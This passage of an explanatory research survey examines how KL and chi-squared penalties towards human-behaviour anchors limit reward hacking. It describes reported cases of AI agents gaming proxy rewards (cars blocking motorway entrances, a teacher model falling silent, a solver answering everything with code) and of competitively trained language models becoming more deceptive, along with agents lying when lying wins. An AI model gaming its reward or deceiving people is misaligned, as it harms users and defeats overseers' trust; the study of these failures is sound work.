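where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0.1, the agent now takes the overrated action 90% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the other penalty. At λ = 1, the figures are 0.1% and 0.0003%. Only with a very weak anchor does the order reverse. At λ = 0.05, the agent takes the action 95% of the time instead of 99.8%, because this penalty always reserves some probability for common human actions.

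Human-regularised PPO and spiced self-play, unlike SPACeR, used D_KL(τ ‖ π). This direction helps keep habits that the agent might otherwise drop, such as driving at a normal speed. It protects less against a manoeuvre that humans rarely make but the agent overrates, so agents trained this way depend more on accurate estimates of crash risk.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

Most measurements of such penalties come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, which has usually learned to imitate answers written by people.

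*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as the language model moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. The researchers used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

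The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

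In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve a language model's gold score at a given divergence. It made the model settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The experiments also used older GPT-3 models, so they don't test current systems.

Divergence alone does not show how far optimisation has gone. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach similar scores, so a limit that suits one method may be too loose or too strict for another. Gao and colleagues add that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a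 small divergence budget.

Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. GPT-4 judged the answers in that study, so the final measure again did not come from people. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

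In Diplomacy, piKL's score also peaked at an intermediate anchor strength λ, but the designers could find the best value by playing more games. A designer who can measure only the faulty reward cannot tell where the true score begins to fall.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much harm an agent can do while diverging only slightly from human behaviour depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They compare light-tailed rewards with heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of exceeding a high score t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

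Suppose the starting model's average reward is zero. It could raise that average by at least 10 points by giving answers that score over 1,000 in 1% of cases, or over a million in 0.001% of cases. The table shows the divergence for each plan if the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Plan | Divergence with the 1/t³ tail | Divergence with the e^(−t) tail |
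|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in 1% of cases | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 in 0.001% of cases | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, an agent can reach any target average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If the true value of the answers is light-tailed, the extra reward comes from errors in the reward, and the agent may end up no more useful than the starting model. When the reward itself is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward.

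The researchers also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but it is large only for ordinary answers. Strong optimisation then selects ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the true value returns to its starting average.

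Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an unusually high score. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 for a divergence of 13.35 nats, making it an inefficient way to exploit the reward. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text and could have missed much more extreme scores.

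These tests do not explain why the gold score fell in the earlier overoptimisation experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors should not have had that effect. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors and true quality are not independent. They also acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

Rewards for a win, draw or loss are bounded, so unlimited scores of this kind cannot occur in Diplomacy or StarCraft II. They can occur when the reward is profit, because financial gains and losses are heavy-tailed. Limiting a trading agent's reward to a fixed range would remove the extreme scores, but also the agent's reason to avoid losses beyond that range. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that every penalised agent will find the harmful policies. The policy an agent reaches also depends on how training proceeds.

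### Small deviations that add up

A penalty on actions can also fail to prevent a change that builds up over many steps. Suppose people move a quantity up or down by one unit with equal probability, while the agent moves it up 60% of the time. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, people would usually be within about 63 units of the starting point, but the agent would on average be 200 units above it. The total divergence would be about 20 nats, so at λ = 0.01 the total penalty would be 0.2, and any larger gain in reward would outweigh it.

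*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulator for diabetes treatment in which the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy also counts the cost of insulin and gives it too much weight. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy's actions, but the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range.

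Their remedy is to compare how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, which they call the occupancy measure. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the original policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true result worse than the original policy's. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under the original policy. Then

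true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The chi-squared divergence χ² equals Σ(μ²/μ₀) − 1, where μ and μ₀ are the new and original policies' occupancy measures. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.14. If χ² exceeds about 5.3 with the same r and proxy gain, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

The chi-squared penalty is much harsher than KL on rare events. In the one-in-a-million example, √χ² grows by 1,000 times the increase in the action's probability. With λ√χ² as the penalty, any λ above 0.001 stops the agent from taking the overrated action more often than people do. It also stops the agent from taking a truly better action more often, if people take that action just as rarely.

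The researchers tested several penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with simulated human drivers, and the original policy follows a common model of human driving. The proxy reward is average speed, while the true reward depends on everyone's travel time. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked motorway entrances so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The true rewards in the table are all negative, so numbers closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose results are in thousands.

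| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

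The action penalty prevented the worst outcomes everywhere and worked well in traffic. In glucose control, it did not improve on the original policy, while the penalties on situations and actions achieved most of the possible gain. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than what the penalty compared. These results use the best anchor strength for each type of penalty, selected with the true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure.

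The guarantee also requires that the new policy visit only combinations of situation and action that the original policy visits, and that the designer have an estimate of r. Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to estimate how they differ, and that network can also make errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and uses robust optimisation to plan for unfavourable cases instead of relying on one estimate.

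Penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but not for an agent that holds a long conversation, uses tools, plays Diplomacy or drives. The KL penalties for the game and driving agents in the earlier sections compare actions. AlphaStar's strategy reward comes closest to comparing situations, because it compares what the agent built over a whole game with what a person built.

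### Situations that the human data never covered

An anchor learned from records is an estimate of what people would do in a new situation, and a low divergence from that estimate does not guarantee a low divergence from people. Suppose a clone matches people's behaviour except that it gives a probability of 1% to an action they never take. The divergence between people and the clone, with people as the first argument, is about 0.01. An agent that copies the clone exactly pays no penalty, but its divergence from people, with the agent as the first argument, is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

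*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for an idealised imitator. This imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human actions, with shorter programs getting more. One such program always behaves like a person. Another behaves like a person until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the highest reward. The two programs make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other.

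The second program needs b extra bits of instructions to recognise the event and look for high reward, so the imitator gives it at least 2^(−b) times the weight of the first. Twenty bits would correspond to a factor of about one in a million, or 13.9 nats, though realistic instructions would be longer. Once the event occurs, an agent can act on the second program for a one-off penalty of roughly b bits, however long it continues. This penalty is small if the event and the reward can be described briefly. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and the researchers prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

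Real networks are not such imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's anchor. The teacher got more reward when a small sentiment model scored the student's replies as more positive in tone. The experiment used a total divergence budget rather than a fixed penalty. The teacher could use 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

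When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the anchor, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model rated its silence as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the anchor also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of them on the same strategy and partly succeeded. In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

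A divergence of 10 nats roughly describes behaviour the anchor would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. A limit of 10 nats is not unusually loose. In a game with rewards between 0 and 1, Jacob and colleagues' piKL theorem allows up to 10 nats for a single decision at λ = 0.1, though the actual divergence may be much smaller.

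The experiment also shows why the average divergence per token can mislead. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without increasing the total budget, this average fell, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the total divergence.

The evidence does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem concerns plans that are simple because they maximise the reward. The test used one model, one crude reward and a few training runs, and the resulting agent taught badly but was not dangerous. The test does show that an agent can make a lasting habit of behaviour that has only a small probability under its anchor.

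Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. If three models put an action at 2%, 0.1% and 0%, the anchor uses 0%. The resulting probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, a limit on divergence from this anchor is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

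Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this anchor for large networks. Asking for help also requires someone who can answer in time, which a player mid-match or a car approaching a junction may not have. Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, only the actions with the highest estimated reward become more likely, even when the anchor perfectly copies the trusted person.

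### Bad conduct that people already engage in

As with Cicero, an anchor discourages dishonesty only to the extent that people avoid it. If people lie in 5% of some kind of negotiation, the agent is as likely to lie as not when lying has an advantage of λ ln 19, or about 2.9λ. An action that people take one time in a million needs an advantage of 13.8λ to become that likely. The agent may lie even if its estimates are accurate, because lying may really help it win.

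At λ = 0.1, the advantage would have to be 0.29, a large gain in a game with rewards from 0 to 1. At Cicero's λ, the required advantage would be less than 0.01, which fits the earlier calculation of how easily Cicero could break a promise. A better clone does not help, because it reproduces the real rate of lying more closely.

Removing dishonest examples from the data raises the advantage at which an agent becomes likely to lie, but only by a limited amount. If filtering reduced the probability of lying in the anchor from 5% to 0.1%, the advantage needed for even odds of lying would rise from 2.9λ to 6.9λ. A designer who wants honesty therefore also needs a reward or a rule that concerns honesty directly.

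### Models trained to win an audience

Competition can reward conduct of this kind even when nobody asks for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences by advertising products, campaigning for votes or writing social media posts. They then compared the models' gains in competitive success with changes in the content.

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in content |
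|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to be truthful. An instruction may influence which answers a model tries, but the reward determines which ones it learns to repeat, and here the audience's approval favoured some false claims.

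The increases are hard to interpret without their starting rates. A rise of 188.6% nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but that could mean going from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%. The audiences were simulated, and real customers might notice deception or punish a seller who had misled them before. The results are evidence about what such competition rewards, but they don't measure its effects on people.

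El and Zou's summary of the study mentions truthfulness instructions but no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the results are not evidence that such an anchor failed. An anchor might have reduced invented claims that the original model would almost never make. It would probably have reduced exaggeration less, because exaggeration is common in the human advertising and political writing that language models learn from. A useful follow-up would be to train the models with several anchor strengths and compare how much they deceive at the same level of sales or votes.

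### Self-play and opponent pools for language models

Language models can also train against themselves or one another, and recent methods treat the anchor differently. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which answers them. A reward model scores several answers to each instruction. The Solver learns to write answers that score higher, while the Challenger learns to write instructions whose answers have a low average score.

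The Challenger is a kind of exploiter, and it could succeed by writing nonsense that nobody can answer. Kuba and colleagues keep a KL penalty towards the starting model for both roles and call it "pivotal", because it discourages meaningless instructions. Even with the penalty, the Solver trained with one reward model began to answer most questions with Python code, whether or not code was useful. They added a second reward, in which the starting model rates the clarity and usefulness of each exchange on a seven-point scale. Both roles receive it, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

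In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained by self-play and tested on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. It won 40.6% of comparisons with the starting model, which would win a third of the time against itself because ties are possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did only slightly better, at 40.9%. Removing the quality rating from self-play made little difference, with a win rate of 40.1%. A model could improve by this measure and still become less honest if the judge did not notice.

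In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) train pools of different language models together. Two models answer the same instruction and the others judge the answers, with judges that did well in earlier contests given more weight. A separate program favours instructions that are difficult but still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Early in training, the program tends to match models with very different records, and later it favours evenly matched pairs.

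Like a league, the pool provides varied opponents, but its members learn to give better answers instead of looking for one another's weaknesses. In one version, each model trains on pairs of better and worse answers with its previous checkpoint as the reference, so this anchor moves after every round. Han and colleagues used a similar moving anchor late in their StarCraft II training.

A moving anchor penalises divergence from the agent's previous version. It limits the size of each update and can keep training stable, but it does not preserve the original behaviour because small updates can add up. For example, if an agent doubles the odds of a one-in-a-million action in every round, it takes that action about half the time after 20 rounds. Each version diverges from the previous one by no more than 0.06 nats, but the final policy diverges from the first by 6.4 nats.

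Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drop the reference model. They start from SPIN, a self-play method in which a model learns to prefer annotated answers to its own, with its previous version as the reference. SPIN's training signal fades as the model's answers become more like the annotated ones, and the reference can also leave annotated answers less likely than generated ones. Their method, T-SPIN, instead uses an entropy term that encourages varied answers. It also trains the model to prefer its newer answers to those of the first model. These old answers serve as a baseline for improvement and do not hold the model near its start. The annotated answers still guide training directly, as human actions did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method. With a quarter of the annotated examples, T-SPIN performed about as well as ordinary imitation training on all of them.

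In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. The newer self-play methods differ in how they treat the anchor, the model that the penalty pulls towards. Kuba and colleagues keep it fixed, one version of Hahn and colleagues' method moves it, and T-SPIN removes it. These three papers do not show what the largest developers do now.

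Their main results also concern capability. Hahn and colleagues report that their method had the highest average score across 12 tests of science, reasoning, coding, instruction following and knowledge in all three of their model pools, up to 7.4% above the best competing training method. T-SPIN's tests cover mathematics, knowledge, common sense and instruction following. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model gave annotated answers a higher probability than its own answers, which comes closer to measuring how well it kept to its data. Testing for the problem El and Zou found would require counting false claims as well as wins, and testing robustness would require training new opponents against the finished model.
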